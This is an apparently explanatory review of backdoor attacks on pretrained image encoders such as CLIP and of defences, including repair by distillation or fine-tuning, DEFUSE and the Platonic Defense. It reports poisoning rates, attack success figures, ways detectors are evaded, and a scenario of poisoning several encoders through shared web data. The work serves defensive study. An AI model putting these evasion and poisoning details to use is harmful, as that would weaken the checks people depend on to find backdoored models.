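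### Can a defender check that a repair worked?

Researchers can measure attack success because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger, but a defender with a downloaded encoder cannot. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but it barely changes when a good attack adds a backdoor or a good repair removes one.

This also makes a defence hard to tune. Han and colleagues found that MIMIC reduced attack success effectively when its two balancing constants, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, were above 0.4 and 1,000 respectively, but clean accuracy stayed stable as they changed these values. Someone repairing an unfamiliar encoder therefore couldn't rely on clean accuracy to distinguish settings that removed the backdoor from settings that left it in place.

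A defender can check a repair by planting a known backdoor in a similar encoder, applying the same repair, and measuring the attack's success rate afterwards. This would reveal a repair that doesn't work at all, but a good result applies only to that backdoor. For example, a defender who tested distillation on CTRL and DRUPE might find success rates of about 10% for each, but if the suspect encoder contained BLTO, the rate after distillation would be about 41%. Testing more attacks would broaden the check, but an attacker can choose one that the defender has not tried, so the results do not give the probability that an unknown backdoor is gone.

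Scanning the repaired encoder with DECREE has the same problem, because a high score could mean either that the repair worked or that the remaining backdoor is a kind DECREE misses. Even testing the encoder with the known trigger might not reveal a backdoor. Jin and colleagues' trigger worked on only 0.01% of images before the victim fine-tuned the model, so a test at that stage would have found nothing.

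Some recent defences check each image when someone uses the encoder, rather than vetting the encoder beforehand. Huang and colleagues divide an image into 256 small squares and mask them one at a time in random order, stopping after three-quarters. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered image's embedding hardly moves until the masks cover enough of the trigger, then jumps. The method flags an image if its embeddings form more than one cluster. It needs no clean set, but it requires nearly 200 embeddings per image and assumes that an active trigger almost entirely determines the embedding. An entangled trigger might leave more of the original content in the embedding and cause a smaller jump.

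*DEFUSE* uses an image generator to turn each embedding back into a picture. If a photograph of a frog comes back as a truck, the encoder has probably responded to a trigger. The defender compares what the pictures show rather than individual pixels, because an embedding does not contain enough detail to restore the original exactly. This requires a second encoder, such as Meta's DINOv2, which the defender must trust to have no backdoor. Both methods can protect a particular use of an encoder without showing that the encoder is clean.

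A certified guarantee would go further by proving that no trigger of a given kind, known or unknown, can move an encoder's embeddings by more than a set amount. Nobody appears to have published such a guarantee for a downloaded self-supervised encoder. Jia and colleagues got no guarantees from PatchGuard against BadEncoder, even for downstream classifiers.

DECREE gives no guarantee either, because the size it finds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest working pattern. A guarantee would require a lower limit, which means ruling out every pattern below some safe size. An encoder with a score of 0.276 could still have a working pattern with a score of 0.03 that the search missed.

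Such a proof may be impossible even for many clean encoders, because ordinary networks also respond strongly to some small changes that nobody planted. Failing to prove it would therefore not indicate a backdoor. A proof would also apply only to the triggers it covered, so a guarantee against small patches would not cover faint whole-image changes like CTRL's.

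## Do these defences carry over to large released encoders?

The evidence for distillation comes mostly from small encoders. Han and colleagues repaired 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, and Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100. CLIP learned from 400 million unreleased image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 also learned from far more images than these studies used. Detection scales more easily because a trigger search needs only a modest number of images. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on ImageNet and CLIP encoders. By contrast, distillation into a new student has to use the clean set to rebuild everything the encoder can do.

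### What a clean set would cost

| Training data | Size | 4% clean set | 5% clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 127,000 images | about 5,100 | about 6,300 |
| CLIP | 400 million pairs | 16 million | 20 million |

MIMIC used 2,000 clean images, and the same share of CLIP's data would be 16 million pairs. At two seconds a pair, one person would need almost 9,000 hours to check them all, or more than four years of full-time work. Some poisoned pairs might still remain, since a checker would be unlikely to notice a faint trigger like CTRL's. Missing even a few could matter. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, cite an earlier attack that succeeded at least 80% of the time after poisoning 75 of 3 million pairs. At the same rate, a set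 of 16 million would contain 400 poisoned pairs.

The percentage may be the wrong guide, though, because the amount of data a student needs probably depends more on how many different things it must learn to recognise than on the size of the original dataset. A random 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 include about 200 from each class. In CLIP's data, a subject that appears in 100,000 pairs would have a 61% chance of being absent from a random 2,000. A random sample of 16 million would contain about 4,000 examples of that subject, but would still have a 13% chance of missing a rare one that appears in only 50 pairs.

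A student doesn't need an example of every subject, because the teacher gives it a full embedding for each image rather than just a label. It may learn to embed an unfamiliar bird correctly from the teacher's embeddings of other birds. The distillation studies described earlier didn't measure how well students generalize in this way, since none of them distilled a clean student from a backdoored CLIP.

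Training without a teacher gives some idea of the gap to be filled. Verma and colleagues trained CLIP-style models from scratch and measured their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes. These models reached 16% to 17% with 3 million image-text pairs and about 24% with 6 million, while models that started from OpenAI's released CLIP reached about 60%. The from-scratch figures are not the best possible, because the researchers deliberately picked models with similar accuracies for their comparison. But 6 million pairs, only 1.5% of CLIP's training data, was the most their computing resources allowed.

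A student trained on 16 million varied images might well keep most of CLIP's ability on common subjects, but one trained on a few thousand almost certainly would not. Saha and colleagues' student had only 100 classes to learn and still lost 18 points of accuracy with a 5% clean set, but that set was about 3,000 times smaller than 5% of CLIP's data.

CLIP's image embeddings must line up with those of its text encoder, or zero-shot classification stops working. The small studies did not test this requirement. Training a student to match only its teacher's attention maps does not force it to use the same directions in the embedding space. This didn't matter on CIFAR-10, because the researchers trained a new downstream classifier afterwards. For CLIP, a method that also matches the embeddings, as MIMIC does, would be a better starting point.

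### Repairing CLIP by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning keeps the suspect encoder's weights, so it can use far less data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) cleaned CLIP this way in *Perturb and Recover* because training such a model from scratch is very expensive. InverTune, which also changes CLIP's existing weights, needed 50,000 images. However, Verma and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning works can depend on how the model was originally trained.

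They studied CleanCLIP, whose fine-tuning loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{pairs}} + L_{\mathrm{self}}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{pairs}}$ is CLIP's loss, and $L_{\mathrm{self}}$ is a contrastive loss that matches two versions of each image with each other and does the same for two versions of each caption.

The researchers trained some models with $L_{\mathrm{pairs}}$ alone and others with both losses, which usually gives better zero-shot accuracy. They poisoned 0.05% of the training pairs by adding a small patch of random noise to the image and changing the caption to the attack target, "banana". The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in every model trained from scratch. They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, trying up to 14 learning rates, and counted a model as clean if attack success fell to 5% or less. The table gives the best zero-shot accuracy among the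 clean models.

| Training data, from scratch | Pre-trained with $L_{\mathrm{pairs}}$ only | Pre-trained with both losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | 16.0% → 16.5% | 17.0% → 14.2% |
| 6 million pairs | 23.8% → 24.0% | 23.9% → 13.1% |

CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from models trained only to match images with captions, without reducing their accuracy. But the model trained with the combined loss on 6 million pairs lost 45% of its accuracy when cleaned. Another attack put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas. Cleaning after that attack raised accuracy by 10% in relative terms for the model trained only on matching and lowered it by 16% for the one trained with the combined loss.

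One possible reason is that $L_{\mathrm{self}}$ is new to a model trained only on pairs, so it changes the weights enough to disrupt the backdoor. A model already trained with this loss has less to learn from it. The loss may also strengthen the backdoor during pre-training, because a patch that appears in both versions of an image helps the network match them, as in SSL-Backdoor.

The test closest to a released encoder gave worse results. When the researchers started from OpenAI's CLIP and planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, cleaning reduced the model's accuracy by 17% with $L_{\mathrm{pairs}}$ and by 33% with both losses, or roughly 10 and 20 points from a starting accuracy of about 60%. The 100,000 clean pairs equal 3.3% of the smaller dataset used to train from scratch but 0.025% of CLIP's original data, so fine-tuning on them may have narrowed what the model could recognise.

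All these figures are best cases, because Verma and colleagues used the real trigger to choose the learning rate and epoch. A defender without the trigger would have to guess when to stop. They also tested otherwise clean sets that contained a few poisoned pairs, and again only the models trained with $L_{\mathrm{pairs}}$ alone were easy to repair.

An image-text model can also have a backdoor in its text encoder, and repairing the image encoder would not remove it. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) covers this case for CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and LongCLIP. The attack works on captions much as BadEncoder works on images. The detection method tests whether it can elicit the backdoor feature from the suspect model, and it does not need access to the training data.

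### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Screening inputs preserves an encoder's breadth because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. *DEFUSE* does this with Stable Diffusion XL, a public text-to-image model. A small added layer converts the suspect encoder's embedding into four vectors that replace the text prompt. The defender trains this layer and the parts of the generator that process the prompt, so that the generator produces images that match the embeddings. The rest of the generator stays fixed to preserve what it learned in its original training about how photographs look.

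For an input $x$, the method compares the original image with the rebuilt one:

$$s(x) = \cos\left(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(f'(x)))\right)$$

Here $f'$ is the suspect encoder, $G$ is the generator and $\phi$ is a trusted reference encoder, by default DINOv2. If a frog image contains the trigger and the generator returns a truck, the score is low. Inputs that score below 0.1 are flagged.

Comparing pixels instead of using DINOv2 lowered the area under the ROC curve for BadEncoder from 0.93 to 0.69. An earlier detector, *DeDe* (2024), also looks for differences between an input and a decoded image. Its decoder receives part of the original image as well as the embedding, which can let it reconstruct a triggered image correctly. *DEFUSE* reports a test on small traffic-sign images in which a trigger 4 pixels wide reduced *DeDe*'s area under the ROC curve to 0.82, while the attack still worked 96% of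 the time.

The main tests used CLIP vision transformers and 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet-100, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 if half the images had triggers.

| Attack | Encoder | Attack success | DECREE | *DEFUSE* | Triggered images it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
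| SSL-Backdoor | ResNet-18 | 51.2% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 85.2% |
| CTRL | CLIP | 63.6% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 75.5% |
| BLTO | ResNet-18 | 87.2% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 86.8% |
| Carlini and Terzis's caption attack | CLIP | 95.2% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 98.0% |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 93.4% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.47 | 0.81 | 80.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 88.9% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 92.2% |

The BLTO result is encouraging because distillation left most of that backdoor in place. A trigger that shares features with ordinary objects may be hard to remove from an encoder but still easy to detect when someone uses it.

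DECREE gives each encoder one score and does not classify individual images, so *DEFUSE* must have adapted it for the comparison, perhaps by looking for the recovered trigger in each image, but does not explain how. The adapted version caught only 0.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images, although DECREE detected BadEncoder's backdoored encoders almost perfectly in its own tests. It may have recovered a pattern small enough to show that the encoder was backdoored but too unlike the real trigger to identify triggered images. The table therefore shows that *DEFUSE* screens inputs better, but it does not show that DECREE would have passed these encoders as clean. The paper does not compare its method with SSL-Cleanse or distillation.

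### False alarms and other failures

The same tests imply many false alarms. For BadEncoder, 84.3% of the images that raised an alarm had a trigger. If half of the test images had triggers, the method must have flagged about 17% of the clean ones. Triggers would be much rarer in ordinary use, and if one image in a thousand had one, only about one alarm in 190 would be real.

*DEFUSE* includes a test in which fewer images (1%) had a trigger and each defence could discard up to 10% of the data. The last column adds a classifier trained with the help of 10,000 clean images to recognise poisoned ones.

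| Attack | Triggered images found | Attack success before and after filtering | With the added classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 43.8% | 51.2% → 49.1% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 39.4% | 84.1% → 87.9% | 0.1% |
| Caption attack | 92.6% | 95.2% → 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 73.4% | 88.9% → 73.1% | 0.0% |

Without the classifier, filtering stopped only the caption attack. It found 73% of BadCLIP's triggered images, but the rest could still plant the backdoor. With the classifier, filtering worked in all four cases, but this again requires a clean set, though one far smaller than 16 million images.

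The best alarm threshold also varies between datasets. It rose with the average similarity between original and rebuilt images, but a linear fit explained only about two-thirds of the variation. Crowded scenes and images without a clear main object tend to have low similarity, so they are probably the most likely to cause false alarms. The generator was trained only on ImageNet photographs but worked on unfamiliar kinds of images. Its ROC area was 0.90 for chest X-rays, 0.98 for skin lesions and about 0.95 for aerial photographs, although it flagged 17% of the clean X-rays.

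An attacker who knows the method can add faint noise to a triggered image to make the rebuilt picture seem more similar. In a test on 50 images, this reduced the ROC area to 0.78. Adding random noise before screening raised it to 0.90, but the attackers had not prepared for that step.

Screening an image takes much more computation than embedding it. About 20 steps of the image generator were enough for the best performance, but each step is a pass through a large network and must be run for every input. The defender must also adapt the generator to each suspect encoder, which took one pass through roughly 900,000 images.

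The defender can also use the generator to try to correct an image instead of rejecting it, by adding some noise to the image and letting the generator rebuild it. This reduced the success rate of the caption attack from 95.2% to 8.0% and of BadCLIP from 88.9% to zero. But the CLIP models still misclassified most of the triggered images, getting only 22% and 28% of them right, compared with 60% or more of clean images.

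### What if the reference encoder has a backdoor?

The images used to adapt the generator do not have to be perfectly clean. Detection hardly changed when up to 30,000 of them (3.3%) were poisoned. The researchers suggest that the generator's earlier training stops it from learning to turn a truck embedding back into a frog image.

Relying on DINOv2 as the reference is a more serious weakness, and *DEFUSE* does not test a compromised reference. The formula implies that an attacker would need to backdoor both encoders with the same trigger and target. DINOv2 would then also embed the triggered frog as a truck, which would match the rebuilt truck, and the image would pass. If DINOv2's backdoor led to a different class, such as "airplane", the mismatch would remain.

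A compromised generator would help the attacker less. It receives only the embedding, which contains little information about the frog in the original image, so it would have trouble generating a picture that passes the test. It could still cause false alarms by generating the wrong object for clean images.

### Comparing independently trained encoders

The Platonic Defense, developed by several of the same researchers, works without generating images. Chen and colleagues pass each input through the suspect encoder and a few trusted reference encoders, then check whether the embeddings are compatible. The default references are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP.

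The name comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained separately converge on similar representations because they all learn from the same world. Two encoders often agree on which images are similar, even though there is no reason for the individual numbers in their embeddings to match. If DINOv2 places one frog photograph near certain others, CLIP will tend to do the same. Chen and colleagues measured how often eight models agree about an image's nearest neighbours, and found substantial agreement among the encoders trained to recognise images, even across different designs and training methods. Networks with the same designs but random weights showed almost no agreement, so the agreement comes from training.

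A backdoor should break this agreement between the suspect encoder and the references on images that contain the trigger. The trigger makes the suspect encoder treat a frog as a truck, but the references were not trained to respond to the trigger, so they should still recognise the frog.

Since embeddings from different encoders are not directly comparable, the defender trains a network to convert them into vectors that are. Write $h_s$ for the suspect encoder's converted vector and $h_k$ for that of reference $k$. With $K$ references, the compatibility score is

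$$-E = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,\,h_k) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants and $E$ is called the energy. The network trains on clean images and learns to give low energy when all the embeddings come from one image and high energy when some come from another. It never needs a triggered image or a label. At test time, a high energy raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references. Their proof uses random mismatches, in which the suspect's embedding comes from an unrelated image. A triggered image produces a similar mismatch, but the attacker chooses the target, so the mismatch may be small if, for example, the target is a toad and the input is a frog. The theorem also assumes that the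 mutual information is finite, which is doubtful for the same reason as with MIMIC. The researchers suggest treating the embeddings as slightly noisy to avoid this problem.

### Correcting the embedding without repairing the encoder

The Platonic Defense leaves the encoder's weights and its backdoor in place. Besides raising alarms, it can correct individual embeddings before a downstream classifier receives them, a step Chen and colleagues call purification. They train a second version of the network to recover a clean embedding from a noisy copy, guided by the reference embeddings. At test time, this network moves the suspect embedding step by step towards one that fits the references.

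They tested the method on two vision transformers, each with backdoors added by further training on poisoned data. The averages were:

| Encoder | Attacks | ROC area for detection | Attack success, before and after correction | Accuracy on clean images after correction | Accuracy on triggered images after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 7 | 0.94 | 99.2% → 3.4% | 77.5% | 66.5% |
| CLIP | 2 | 0.95 | 98.8% → 0.0% | 64.0% | 54.8% |

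Correction restored the right class for most triggered images, which the generator in *DEFUSE* failed to do. Correction was weakest against Noisy-Alignment, a data-poisoning attack, which still succeeded 18% of the time. Training one network for both detection and correction reduced that rate to 4%.

Existing detectors beat the Platonic Defense on both encoders, but no single one did so on both. Beatrix averaged 0.97 on DINO but only 0.59 on CLIP, while DetectCLIP reached 1.00 on CLIP but scored 0.31 on DINO, worse than guessing. The Platonic Defense, which compares encoders, works reasonably well on both kinds, so the defender does not have to choose a detector to suit the attack.

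Chen and colleagues also tried to correct embeddings without references, by adjusting them until the decoder from *DeDe* could reproduce the image. On BadEncoder, this lowered attack success from 100% to 22.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 88.4% to 47.4% and almost no triggered images were classified correctly. The decoder could be used to detect a wrong embedding but not to determine the correct one, which is the information the references provide.

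The reference encoders, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, may supply most of the corrected embedding. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the two backdoored CLIP models had zero-shot accuracies of 50% and 47% before any defence, well below the 64% in the main test after correction. Removing the backdoor alone would probably not raise accuracy that much. The correction may work partly by translating information from SigLIP2 and DINOv2 into a CLIP embedding. This would still be useful, because CLIP's text encoder and any existing downstream classifiers could continue to work, but the result would depend heavily on the references.

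Running this defence takes less computation than generating images. The defender embeds each input with two more encoders of about the same size as the suspect, and the correcting network processes only embeddings. A ten-step correction gave the highest accuracy of the speeds compared and needed 36 evaluations of that network. Two steps took much less computation but reduced accuracy on triggered images to 11.2% for Noisy-Alignment. The defender must also train the network on clean ImageNet images for each suspect encoder.

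Chen and colleagues discuss DECREE, SSL-Cleanse and distillation as earlier work, but they do not compare their method with any of these or with *DEFUSE*.

### What if several encoders share the backdoor?

Unlike *DEFUSE*, the Platonic Defense was tested directly with compromised references. Chen and colleagues added AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two references and assumed an attacker who knew about the defence and could corrupt some of the four.

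| Compromised references | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 or VLM2Vec alone | 58.9–59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Any two without SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8% | 0.0–0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3% | 46.2–78.2% |
| The three others without SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4% | 67.9–96.0% |
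| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Which references are clean matters more than how many. The defence mostly still worked when SigLIP2 was the only clean reference, but began to fail when SigLIP2 was the only compromised one. The accuracy figures suggest that the suspect encoder in this test was CLIP. If so, SigLIP2 may have mattered so much because it also learned from images and captions, and so predicts CLIP's embeddings best. The default set-up uses only SigLIP2 and DINOv2 as references, so a backdoor in SigLIP2 would probably do even more damage there.

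An attacker might be able to corrupt encoders at several companies without breaking into any of them, because many encoders learn from images collected on the web. If the same poisoned images entered several training sets, the encoders could learn the same trigger and target. They would then agree about a triggered image, and the defence would treat that agreement as a sign of safety.
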